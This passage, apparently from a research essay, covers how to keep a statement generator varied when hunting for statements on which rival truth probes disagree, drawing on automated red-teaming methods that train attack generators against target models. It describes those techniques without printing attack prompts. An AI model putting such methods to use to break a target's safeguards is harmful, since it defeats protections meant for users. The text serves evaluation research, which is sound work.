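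A larger β weakens the effect of small reward gaps. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 bits multiplies the odds by only 2.7. A larger β also lowers the split rate, by an amount that depends on the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. At 0.3, on a task called PantryPlan, the model stayed as varied as it had been before training and solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut that success rate to 20.7%. Replay, which trains the model again on verified solutions from earlier in training, reached 81.6% on MathIR, though with less variety.

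*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that the penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat, and can hold back learning if the original model is weak. A model that writes only one statement in 500 that splits the probes is weak in this sense, so replaying different kinds of statements that split the probes may work better than a heavy penalty.

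GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. They pick a good output z that the reference model writes often, and raise the reward of rarer good outputs until all of them have the same probability in the best solution. The ratio above gives the necessary reward:

D′(s) = D(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(s)]

In the 100-to-1 example, the rarer statements need a bonus of 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 bits. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in both language models and models that design molecules.

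For split statements, the method needs a strict validity judge. The reference model assigns garbled statements low probability, so they would get a large bonus if the judge accepted them. The method also equalizes the probability of individual statements rather than kinds of statement, so if there are 100 times as many misconceptions as other split statements, misconceptions will still make up 99% of the output.

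### Where the narrowing begins

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracks changes during training. In each of 24 iterations, a generator wrote 16 test prompts for each of 96 tasks, a target model answered them, and a classifier judged whether each prompt had succeeded. The generator received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a KL weight of 0.005 and no reward for variety.

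To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 other tasks, converted them to embeddings, and averaged the distances between prompts for the same task. Diversity retention is this average divided by the untrained generator's average, so a value of 0.5 means that half the original spread is left. Tava compared a frozen target with one that learned to resist after every second iteration, and also tried the learning target with half the generator's learning rate:

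| Target | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 | Success at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67.3% |
| Adapting | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Adapting, half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53.4% |

The untrained generator succeeded 4.3% of the time. Variety narrowed earlier with the frozen target, but by iteration 24 the result with the adapting target was almost the same. Slower learning also delayed the narrowing, partly because the generator had made less progress.

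Tava's records suggest that the narrowing begins with the reward. From the first iteration on, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set of prompts, and training made the generator more likely to write prompts like them. A prompt whose nearest neighbor in the previous iteration had succeeded was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. Late in the run with the adapting target, more than 80% of prompts shared the same four-word opening. The generator had largely stopped using other openings, even though prompts with them still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for prompts with the shared one.

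This evidence is only suggestive. Tava ran each setup once, with one random seed, and did not change the reward to test whether the narrowing would stop. The frozen and adapting runs had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The evidence that narrowing occurs at all is stronger. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained against an adapting target with three different seeds, and retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In two of those runs, retention first rose well above 1, so an early check can miss the later narrowing.

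Candidate truth probes stay fixed, like the frozen target, so a generator trained to write statements that split them may also lose variety early. The disagreement score could make this worse. With a success-or-failure reward, a group of prompts that all succeed provides no further training signal, but a graded score still favors the highest-scoring statement when every statement in the group splits the probes. A researcher could reweight the probes after each batch of labels so that the target changes, but Tava's results suggest that this would only delay the loss of variety.

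### Rewards for being different

The most direct remedy is to pay the generator for variety. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, added a reward based on the distances between the prompts in a batch. In its simplest form, for statement i in a batch of n, such a reward is

B(sᵢ) = the average of 1 − cos(φ(sᵢ), φ(sⱼ)) over the other n − 1 statements

Here φ(s) is the embedding of statement s, and cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Casper and colleagues took the embeddings from the model under test. A researcher working with truth probes already has the probed model's activations, so this reward would need hardly any extra computation.

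They trained generators to draw toxic text from GPT-2 XL and false statements from a version of GPT-3, then repeated both experiments without the variety term. In the first repeat, the generator wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none succeeded. In the second, 61 of 100 samples were the same prompt. So variety was necessary for success as well as for coverage, at least with these old models. But even with the term, the generators in the second experiment still wrote mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia.

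A reward computed within one batch has no memory, so a generator could earn it by writing the same varied batch every time. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each new prompt with all earlier ones. In the notation used here, each statement would earn

D(s) − β log [π(s)/π_ref(s)] − λ₀ log π(s) + λ₁B₁(s) + λ₂B₂(s)

The third term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for being less predictable. B₁ falls as the statement shares more word sequences with earlier statements, and B₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. The researcher has to tune the weights λ, because too much reward for novelty would outweigh the score.

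Against three small target models, this method produced more varied successful prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning, with an equal or higher success rate. Simpler fixes worked less well. None of the KL weights tested gave both variety and success, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped, but not as much as this method. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings but left the overlap in wording unchanged. This is plausible, since a generator can be unpredictable while still recombining the same few ideas.

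Novelty rewards also expose errors in the score. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model with safety training. But one of their published examples is a reply claiming that college football is not a real activity. The reply is absurd but hardly toxic, and the classifier still gave it a 51% probability of being toxic. Similarly, a generator rewarded for novelty will find more statements on which two truth probes disagree for no good reason, so it needs a better validity judge than a repetitive generator does.

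The novelty reward can become less effective at discouraging repetition as the history grows. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DiveR-CT* that each new output has less effect on the average similarity. Suppose a statement has an average similarity of 0.20 to 10,000 earlier ones. After the generator repeats it 100 times, the average is still only about 0.21, so the reward barely falls. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each output with its nearest neighbors in the history. With the ten nearest, the average similarity reaches 1 after ten copies.

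They also replaced maximizing the success score with a requirement that the average score reach a threshold. The weight on that requirement automatically rises or falls depending on whether the generator meets it. With truth probes, a researcher could similarly treat all statements above 0.3 bits as equally good. A statement worth 0.46 bits would then have no advantage over one worth 0.36, which removes the exponential effect of small gaps in score. The generator would still tend to produce statements the reference model makes likely, and the novelty reward would have to counteract that tendency.

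### Separate goals and repeated attempts

A generator given one general instruction has to produce variety on its own. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model to produce thousands of different goals, each with its own criterion for success. They then trained a generator to write an effective prompt for whichever goal it received. They also rewarded it for staying close to an example written for that goal, which kept it from writing the same prompt for every goal.

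In the multi-step version, the generator made five attempts at each goal during training. It received its earlier attempts as input, and from the second attempt on it also earned

1 − the highest similarity to any earlier attempt at the same goal

In a further variant, Beutel and colleagues removed from each embedding the directions that distinguish one goal from another, so that the similarity would reflect mainly style. They trained three generators with each method and averaged the results over ten attempts per goal. Variety here is the average cosine distance between prompts:

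| Method | Variety | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Training on the success score alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Separate goals, single step | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Separate goals, multi-step | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Separate goals, multi-step, style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

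Plain training removed nearly all of the prompted model's variety. The multi-step method recovered more than half of it but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. Results varied widely between runs, especially for the novelty reward, whose success rate had an error margin of 0.42.

These figures overstate the effect of the goals. Beutel and colleagues checked whether each prompt had achieved its own goal and found success rates of 15% for the single-step method and 3% for the multi-step ones. The generators had mostly optimized for the general score rather than the specific goal. This problem did not arise in a second experiment, where the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success, and the multi-step generator succeeded 42% of the time.

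For split statements, a goal could be a topic combined with a type of claim, such as "plants, a claim about classification". The disagreement score is necessarily the same for every goal, so the second experiment's solution can't be used. A judge would have to check that each statement fits its goal, and the reward should be close to zero if it doesn't.

Beutel and colleagues multiplied the parts of the reward, which keeps a statement from winning on novelty alone. Suppose an ordinary fact on a new subject scores 0.003 bits for disagreement and 0.90 for novelty, while the banana statement scores 0.46 bits and 0.30. Adding the scores puts the ordinary fact ahead, 0.90 to 0.76, but multiplying them puts the banana statement ahead, 0.14 to 0.003. Beutel and colleagues also penalized length, because their generators could raise the measured variety by adding arbitrary text.

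### Sampling in proportion to the score

Another approach changes what training aims for. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. For split statements, the target would be

π(s) = D(s) / Z

where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible statements. With this target, statements worth 0.46 and 0.36 bits appear in a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 under the penalized objective at β = 0.02. The reference model's 100-to-1 preference also disappears, because π_ref is not in the formula.

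The usual training loss for a language model is

[log Z + log π(s) − log D(s)]²

It is zero for every statement only when the generator matches the target. But nobody can add up the scores of all possible statements, so training has to estimate Z along the way, and poor estimates make it unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing two outputs at a time:

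[log (π(s₁)/π(s₂)) − log (D(s₁)/D(s₂))]²

They proved that this loss has the same best solution. In their main test, each method wrote 1,024 prompts for a small Qwen model. They then grouped the successful prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and counted the groups:

| Method | Success | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
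| Standard GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Three of these methods would look interchangeable if compared only by success rate. The exact counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to share a group.

Proportional sampling needs some other protection against nonsense. With the raw reward alone, both kinds of GFlowNet settled on gibberish and found no successful prompts. Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability fixed that but confined the generator to text the reference model was already likely to write, so the pairwise version found only 20 distinct successes. Kwon and colleagues did better with a filter on fluency, which gives zero reward if the least likely words in a prompt are too improbable. This raised the count to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards raised it to 121. (The last step reduces the influence of noise in the reward.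 Fixed probes return the same score every time, so it may matter less for them.)

Ordinary facts would also be a problem because there are so many of them. Suppose one fluent statement in 500 scores 0.46 bits and the rest are ordinary facts that score 0.003 each. The ordinary facts together score about 1.5 bits, so only about 24% of a perfect GFlowNet's output would be high-scoring statements. Squaring the scores before training raises that share to 98%. It also increases the ratio between 0.46 and 0.36 from 1.3 to 1.6, but that distortion is still far smaller than the exponential one.

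*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also trains toward a target distribution, here for solutions to reasoning problems. It compares the mix of solutions in each batch with a target mix based on their rewards, and penalizes the difference. Both methods are recent, and neither paper tested its method on statements about facts.

### Repetition without training

Prompted generators also repeat themselves. One proposed cause is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Chatbots trained on such ratings learn to give typical answers. A generator asked repeatedly for a surprising fact about food may therefore produce the same few facts.

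Verbalized sampling is a prompting method meant to counter this. The model lists several answers in one response, with a probability for each, and a program draws from the list. It is unclear whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports tests in which asking for all the answers in one list, without probabilities, worked about as well or better. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of the possible answers with a plain list and 93.8% with probabilities, while GPT-4o covered 92.8% with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities. A search for split statements doesn't need the probabilities, because a program scores everything on the list.

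Random choices should also come from a program. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the intended distribution. A generator that picks its own "random" topics will probably favor a few of them too. Other remedies listed in *Sample What You Say* (2026) include having the model write a random string before it answers and varying superficial features of the prompt between calls.

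Using several models may add less variety than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the same open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed how much this kind of result shows. The original study compared answers to the same request against a baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which will always have less in common. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed much of the measured sameness to this effect, and found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They left open whether a real problem remains. Their objection also applies to split statements, so a researcher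 who wants to know whether a generator has become repetitive about fruit should compare its statements with other statements about fruit.

### Counting the reasons for a split

All these methods need a measure of variety, and the usual measures can disagree. In Tava's runs, the distance between embeddings fell by a quarter to a half, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of broad strategies became more even as the prompts within each strategy became more alike. Beutel and colleagues observed that the novelty method's prompts scored as varied on their metrics but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

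Statements for comparing rival truth probes should vary in why the probes disagree. "Sugar makes children hyperactive" and "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" differ in subject and wording, but both may split probes A and B because they are popular misconceptions. "A banana is a vegetable" and "A banana is not a vegetable" are nearly identical, yet only the second would expose a probe that mishandles negation. A variety reward based on embeddings would be higher for the first pair, even though the second pair could reveal a different fault.

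A researcher can look for the reason two probes disagree on a statement by changing one feature of it at a time. "Lightning never strikes on a Tuesday" is as false as the saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice, but nobody believes it. If both probes classify the new statement as false, they probably disagreed on the original because it is popular. If they still disagree, the word "never" is a more likely cause. A language model could write such variations for each high-scoring statement, and the researcher would need few trusted labels because the test compares the probes' outputs with each other.

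Once a judge has sorted the statements by reason, the researcher can measure how varied the reasons are. Tava used a concentration index, which adds up the squares of each reason's share of the statements. Suppose 200 split statements consist of 180 misconceptions, 15 negations and 5 surprising numbers. The shares are 0.90, 0.075 and 0.025, and their squares add up to 0.816. Dividing 1 by this sum gives an effective number of reasons, here about 1.2. Three equally common reasons would give 3, so this collection is hardly more varied than one with a single reason.

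The same shares can feed into the reward. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains a model to produce categories of output with chosen frequencies, and one of its rewards for an output in category z is

log P*(z) − log P(z)

where P*(z) is the target share of the category and P(z) is its current share. If the target is one third for each reason, a misconception earns −0.99, a negation 1.49 and a surprising number 2.59. The rewards move toward zero as the shares approach the target. Added to the disagreement score for valid split statements, this would pay for new reasons instead of new wording. It can only balance reasons that somebody has already named, however, and a generator could exploit a judge that sorts statements carelessly.

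With more than two candidate probes, variety can also be measured by which probes label each statement true and which label it false. Eight probes can divide in many ways, and two statements that divide them differently help eliminate different probes. Rewarding rare divisions would therefore favor variety that helps choose among the probes, without requiring a list of reasons. This is little help with two probes, because they can disagree in only two ways, with A labeling the statement true and B labeling it false, or the reverse.

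The most convincing test of variety is whether one set of examples makes another redundant. Kwon and colleagues trained the target model to refuse the prompts that one method had found, then attacked it with another method's prompts. The target still failed against 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts after training on the standard GFlowNet's, but against only 0.03% when the two sets were swapped. Stable-GFlowNet evidently found weaknesses that the other method missed, and this conclusion does not depend on how embeddings are grouped.

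With truth probes, the equivalent is to choose a probe using the labels for one group of statements and test it on another. Suppose probe A is right on 19 of 20 misconceptions that split the probes but only 5 of 20 negated statements. The two groups then contain different information, even if their embeddings are similar. If A wins by the same margin on both groups, the second may add only more labels of the same kind.

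## What the generator fails to think of

A generator can write varied statements and still never write the kind on which two truth probes disagree. In this section, a family is a group of statements on which the probes disagree for the same reason. Popular misconceptions form one family, and negated sentences that one probe mishandles form another. A search can miss a family for at least four reasons.

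The generator may lack the knowledge to write some useful statements. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that language models keep failing on facts that are rare in their training text, including specialized, cultural and time-bound ones. A weak generator can't write about an enzyme it has never encountered, even if the probed model's activations separate true claims about that enzyme from false ones. But the generator doesn't need to know whether its statements are true, which makes this gap smaller than it looks. It can write "The Dnieper is longer than the Danube" without knowing which is longer, if it has heard of both rivers. And if only the probed model knows a fact, nobody can supply a trusted label for it, so the omissions that matter most are facts that an expert could check but the generator has never encountered.

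The generator may also have the knowledge and almost never use it. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) tested this with 200 templates, such as one about a person with a food allergy, an ingredient and a dish. GPT-4 filled in the blanks twice, once normally and once with an instruction to use less frequent terms. Another language model then measured how likely the statements were. The average log likelihood of the ordinary statements minus that of the "rare" ones was −0.02, so the "rare" statements were no rarer. Ten wordings of the instruction gave similar results. A program that filled one blank at a time, collecting up to 200 values and favoring the least likely, raised the difference to 0.48. It also produced correct statements 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4. Current models probably follow the instruction better than GPT-4 did, but they still learn by predicting likely text.

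Refusals are a third cause. A generator with safety training may decline to write false medical claims or accusations against politicians. If probe B follows political leaning, as the probes trained on the LIAR data tended to, partisan claims are the ones that would reveal it. A researcher can count open refusals by topic, but it is harder to notice when the generator writes something blander than requested. This is another reason for the judge to check that each statement fits the requested topic.

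Finally, generators from different companies may have the same habits, in which case adding a second one contributes little.

### Whether the reward can make up for blind spots

A pessimist would argue that researchers will miss any disagreement on statements the generator fails to write. The natural reply is that the probes supply the reward, so training will reinforce statements that make them disagree, even if the generator couldn't have predicted or explained the disagreement. Perez and colleagues' generator, for example, asked about being invisible without being told to.

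This reply is right about understanding, but training can only reinforce statements that the generator samples. If a family has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the generator has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a statement from a given family, 500,000 samples have about a 39% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million samples, and a single appearance may have little effect on the weights.

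Research on training models to solve problems suggests that this limit matters in practice. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main comparisons. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised the success rate on one attempt from 12% to 96%. But with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them, so training had made the puzzles much easier to solve without adding any that the original model couldn't solve. Across all the tests, one trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once.

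*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their originals. A problem counted as newly solved if the original finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only 3.5% held up on resampling or reading. In a separate training run, the reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it.

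A generator of split statements has an advantage over these models because its disagreement score is graded. A wrong answer in mathematics usually gets no reward, while a weak disagreement gets a little. Rewarding weak disagreements can lead the generator to similar statements it has never written, but only if there are intermediate statements that score higher than those around them. If probe B is wrong only on claims about medieval coinage, and no similar statements produce even a small disagreement, the reward won't steer the generator toward coinage.

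Training also narrows the generator's output, which makes an isolated family even rarer. Sampling from the reference model throughout training is therefore worthwhile, because the reference model may still write statements that the generator has stopped writing.

### The probed model as its own generator

Using the probed model as the generator removes the knowledge gap between the two. But the model may then write mainly about subjects it handles well, where the probes may be least likely to disagree.

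Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured a similar effect in model-written tests. Seven models each wrote tests and took one another's. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written test. By this measure, models gained 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding on their own tests.

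Yuan and colleagues separated this advantage into three parts. In mathematics, the choice of questions accounted for about 18% of it, the style of writing for 15%, and wrong answer keys for 67%. In language understanding, wrong answer keys accounted for 80%. Choosing favorable questions therefore had a small effect, and wrong answer keys are the larger danger because a model that writes one tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that models ranked themselves first on translation tests that they had generated and scored. The probed model may be a reasonable source of statements, but it should not supply the trusted labels.

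A different model can be a useful generator even if it is weaker than the probed model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. The large models then correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the small model got right and the large model still got wrong when trained on correct labels instead. The small models' labels therefore carried information that the large models lacked. A weaker generator might likewise write about subjects that the probed model would neglect. It is sensible to use both, and the second generator's value depends on how much its gaps differ from the first's.

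### How similar language models are

Most measurements of similarity compare models' mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore used a measure of the form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

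Their version, called CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend. On a leaderboard of 349 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and about 2 on the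 smaller. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for developer.

Choosing a generator from another company is therefore a weak safeguard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured errors in judging answers and found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

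That last figure suggests picking a second generator of a different capability level. The evidence for also picking one from a different model family is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 within families of vision-language models and 0.53 across them, and estimated that 17 such models were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) detected no difference between same-family and cross-family pairs among 15 small models that estimated quantities.

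The most important omissions in a search are those that every generator shares, and comparing models in pairs can underestimate how many there are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than their pairwise correlations predicted. The excess remained when the comparison included only one model from each company.

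None of this directly measures what generators fail to write, since a model can answer a question about coins wrongly and still write plenty of statements about coins. *Artificial Hivemind* is more relevant because it compared open-ended writing. Answers from different models to the same request had an average embedding similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 if they responded to the same request. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*'s data exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

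Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but many other comparisons appeared rarely. This is encouraging, because a program that scores every statement can pick out a rare one. However, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Rewording the prompt made the answers more varied but didn't clearly add ideas. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which is within the noise. Rewording prompts to find new families of splits may therefore mostly produce new wording.

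### Planting a known difference

Since nobody can list the families that a generator misses, a researcher can test the search on a known difference. For example, a program can create a false probe B that copies probe A's output p, except on statements that mention a river, where it outputs 1 − p. The generator receives only scores, so B doesn't need to be a real probe.

The researcher can choose triggers that appear in about one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million of the reference model's statements, and repeat the full search for each. The results show how rare a family can be before the search misses it. For a more realistic test, the researcher can train B on labels that are deliberately wrong for one subject. B's errors may spread to related subjects, which would give the generator the intermediate scores that a sharp trigger lacks.

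Someone other than the person running the search should choose the trigger. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as success, because writing a few statements about rivers on which the probes disagree is easier than recognizing that rivers are the cause. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can identify behaviors planted in language models, counts an answer as correct only if it captures the core of the behavior. In one of its prompts, the auditor also learns that a planted behavior exists, whereas a researcher with two real probes can't be sure there is anything to find.

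The test therefore needs a control with no planted difference, because an auditor may report one anyway. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor could report a hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When given an ordinary Llama 70B model with no planted quirk, it correctly concluded that there was none in only 49% of trials under one prompt and 53% under another. A suitable control for truth probes is two copies of one probe, trained on different samples of the same labeled statements. If a model or person reads the statements on which the copies disagree and confidently explains what separates them, similar explanations for the real candidate probes deserve less trust.

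Software testing is a similar task in which the faults are known. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests written by human experts exposed a specific faulty program 93.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the best model. Coding models have improved greatly since, so that gap is out of date. But the models were relatively better at writing a broad set of tests than at triggering one particular fault, and a planted-difference test can check whether a statement generator has the same weakness.

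The generator will probably be worse at finding differences between probes that nobody planted than at finding planted ones. The researcher had to think of the planted differences, and a language model may come up with the same ideas.

### Counting what two generators miss

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many families of split statements exist.

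Suppose one generator finds 40 families, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second generator found 24 of the first one's 40 families, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all families, its 30 imply a total of

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different families, so about four are still missing.

This estimate assumes that one generator is no more likely to find a family that the other has found, which is false when the generators are similar. For example, there might really be 100 families, of which 50 are easy and 50 are so unusual that neither generator ever writes them. If the generators independently find 80% and 60% of the easy ones, we expect them to find 40 and 30 families, with 24 in common. The estimate is still 50, half the true number, and the overlap looks reassuring because both generators miss the same families.

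A related estimate needs only one generator. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a method that Anne Chao published in 1984, which estimates the number of unseen kinds of item from the number that appear exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂). The usual formula is f₁²/(2f₂). If 12 families appear once and six appear twice, the estimate is 12 unseen families. This estimate also tends to be too low, and it doesn't account for families that the generator is practically unable to write.

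Both calculations depend on how the judge divides statements into families. If "misconceptions about food" and "misconceptions about weather" count separately, the lists will be longer and may overlap less, which would raise the estimate. The researcher should set the rules for grouping statements before comparing the lists, and apply them without knowing which generator wrote each statement.

### What finding nothing shows

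Suppose a generator writes 10,000 independent statements and none splits the probes. If its true split rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the split rate is below about 0.03%. For n statements, the limit is roughly 3/n.

The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the statements. If claims about medieval coinage make up one in a million of the generator's statements, 10,000 samples will contain none about 99% of the time. But such claims could make up 1% of the statements the chosen probe later assesses. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares this kind of problem to clinical trials that excluded women. The trials could be valid for the people in them without providing evidence about anyone else.

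The researcher should also freeze the generator and its prompt before drawing the 10,000 samples, because statements written during training, or in a loop that returns scores to the prompt, depend on earlier results. A judge that wrongly rejects surprising statements can also create a clean result.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to judge a failed search as a whole. Let q₁ be the chance that the search reports a difference when there is one, and q₀ the chance that it does so when there isn't. A failed search multiplies the odds that a difference exists by

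(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

We can estimate q₁ from planted differences and get q₀ from the control. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a search that finds nothing lowers the odds of a difference by a factor of nine, so a researcher who began at even odds should end at 10%. If the search finds only 20% of rare planted differences and q₀ is unchanged, the same researcher should still put the probability of a rare difference at 47% after finding nothing. The second failure is almost no evidence against a rare difference, even if both searches used ten thousand statements.

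When a search does find some families, the Good–Turing estimate can help decide whether to continue. It estimates the chance that the next statement belongs to a new family as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of families that have appeared exactly once and n is the number of statements so far. If 20 families have appeared exactly once in 10,000 statements, the estimated chance is about 0.2%.

A researcher who recalculates a confidence limit after every batch, and stops when it looks low enough, will stop too early more often than the stated confidence implies. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often someone checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than both a Good–Turing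 limit corrected for repeated checks and one meant for a single check. The paper also extends the limit to tests drawn from a different distribution than the one expected in use. To apply that extension to truth probes, a researcher would first have to specify what statements the chosen probe will be used on.

### Widening the search

The easiest remedy is to add generators, as Zhang and colleagues did, preferably with different levels of capability, and let them share topics. In Yuan and colleagues' method, each model receives the topics proposed by all the models before it writes questions. Models also paraphrase one another's questions and help correct the answer keys. The whole method raised the average correlation with results on human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, but the benefit of sharing topics alone is uncertain.

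Topics from outside the models can help when all the models neglect the same subjects. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that language models' text is less varied in meaning than human writing or the results of simple web searches. A library classification, an encyclopedia's category list or randomly chosen articles can supply seeds that don't come from a model. Suppose a family appears in one in a million statements without seeds, but in 1% of statements when the seed is the right one out of 1,000 topics. If the program uses all topics equally, the rate rises to one in 100,000, and the chance of finding the family in 500,000 statements rises from 39% to more than 99%.

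The seeds should still pair each topic with a type of claim, because a list of topics alone won't supply new kinds of claim. Filling in a template one blank at a time, as *In Search of the Long-Tail* did, can also produce combinations that a model would rarely write in one go.

Seed statements written by people reflect different habits from a model's. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. But people also have blind spots. *STAR* (2024) notes that human red teamers gravitate toward familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and proposes giving them structured instructions. To collect split statements, a researcher could assign specialists particular subjects and types of claim instead of asking volunteers for anything surprising.

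Human examples can go into the prompt or into supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues trained one model on a mathematics dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of questions solved at least once on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also reports that learning from another model's solutions can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning doesn't. But outside help may not carry over to new subjects. Yang tried five ways of supplying the missing setup of difficult physics problems during reinforcement learning, and none clearly improved on ordinary training when the model was tested on new problems.

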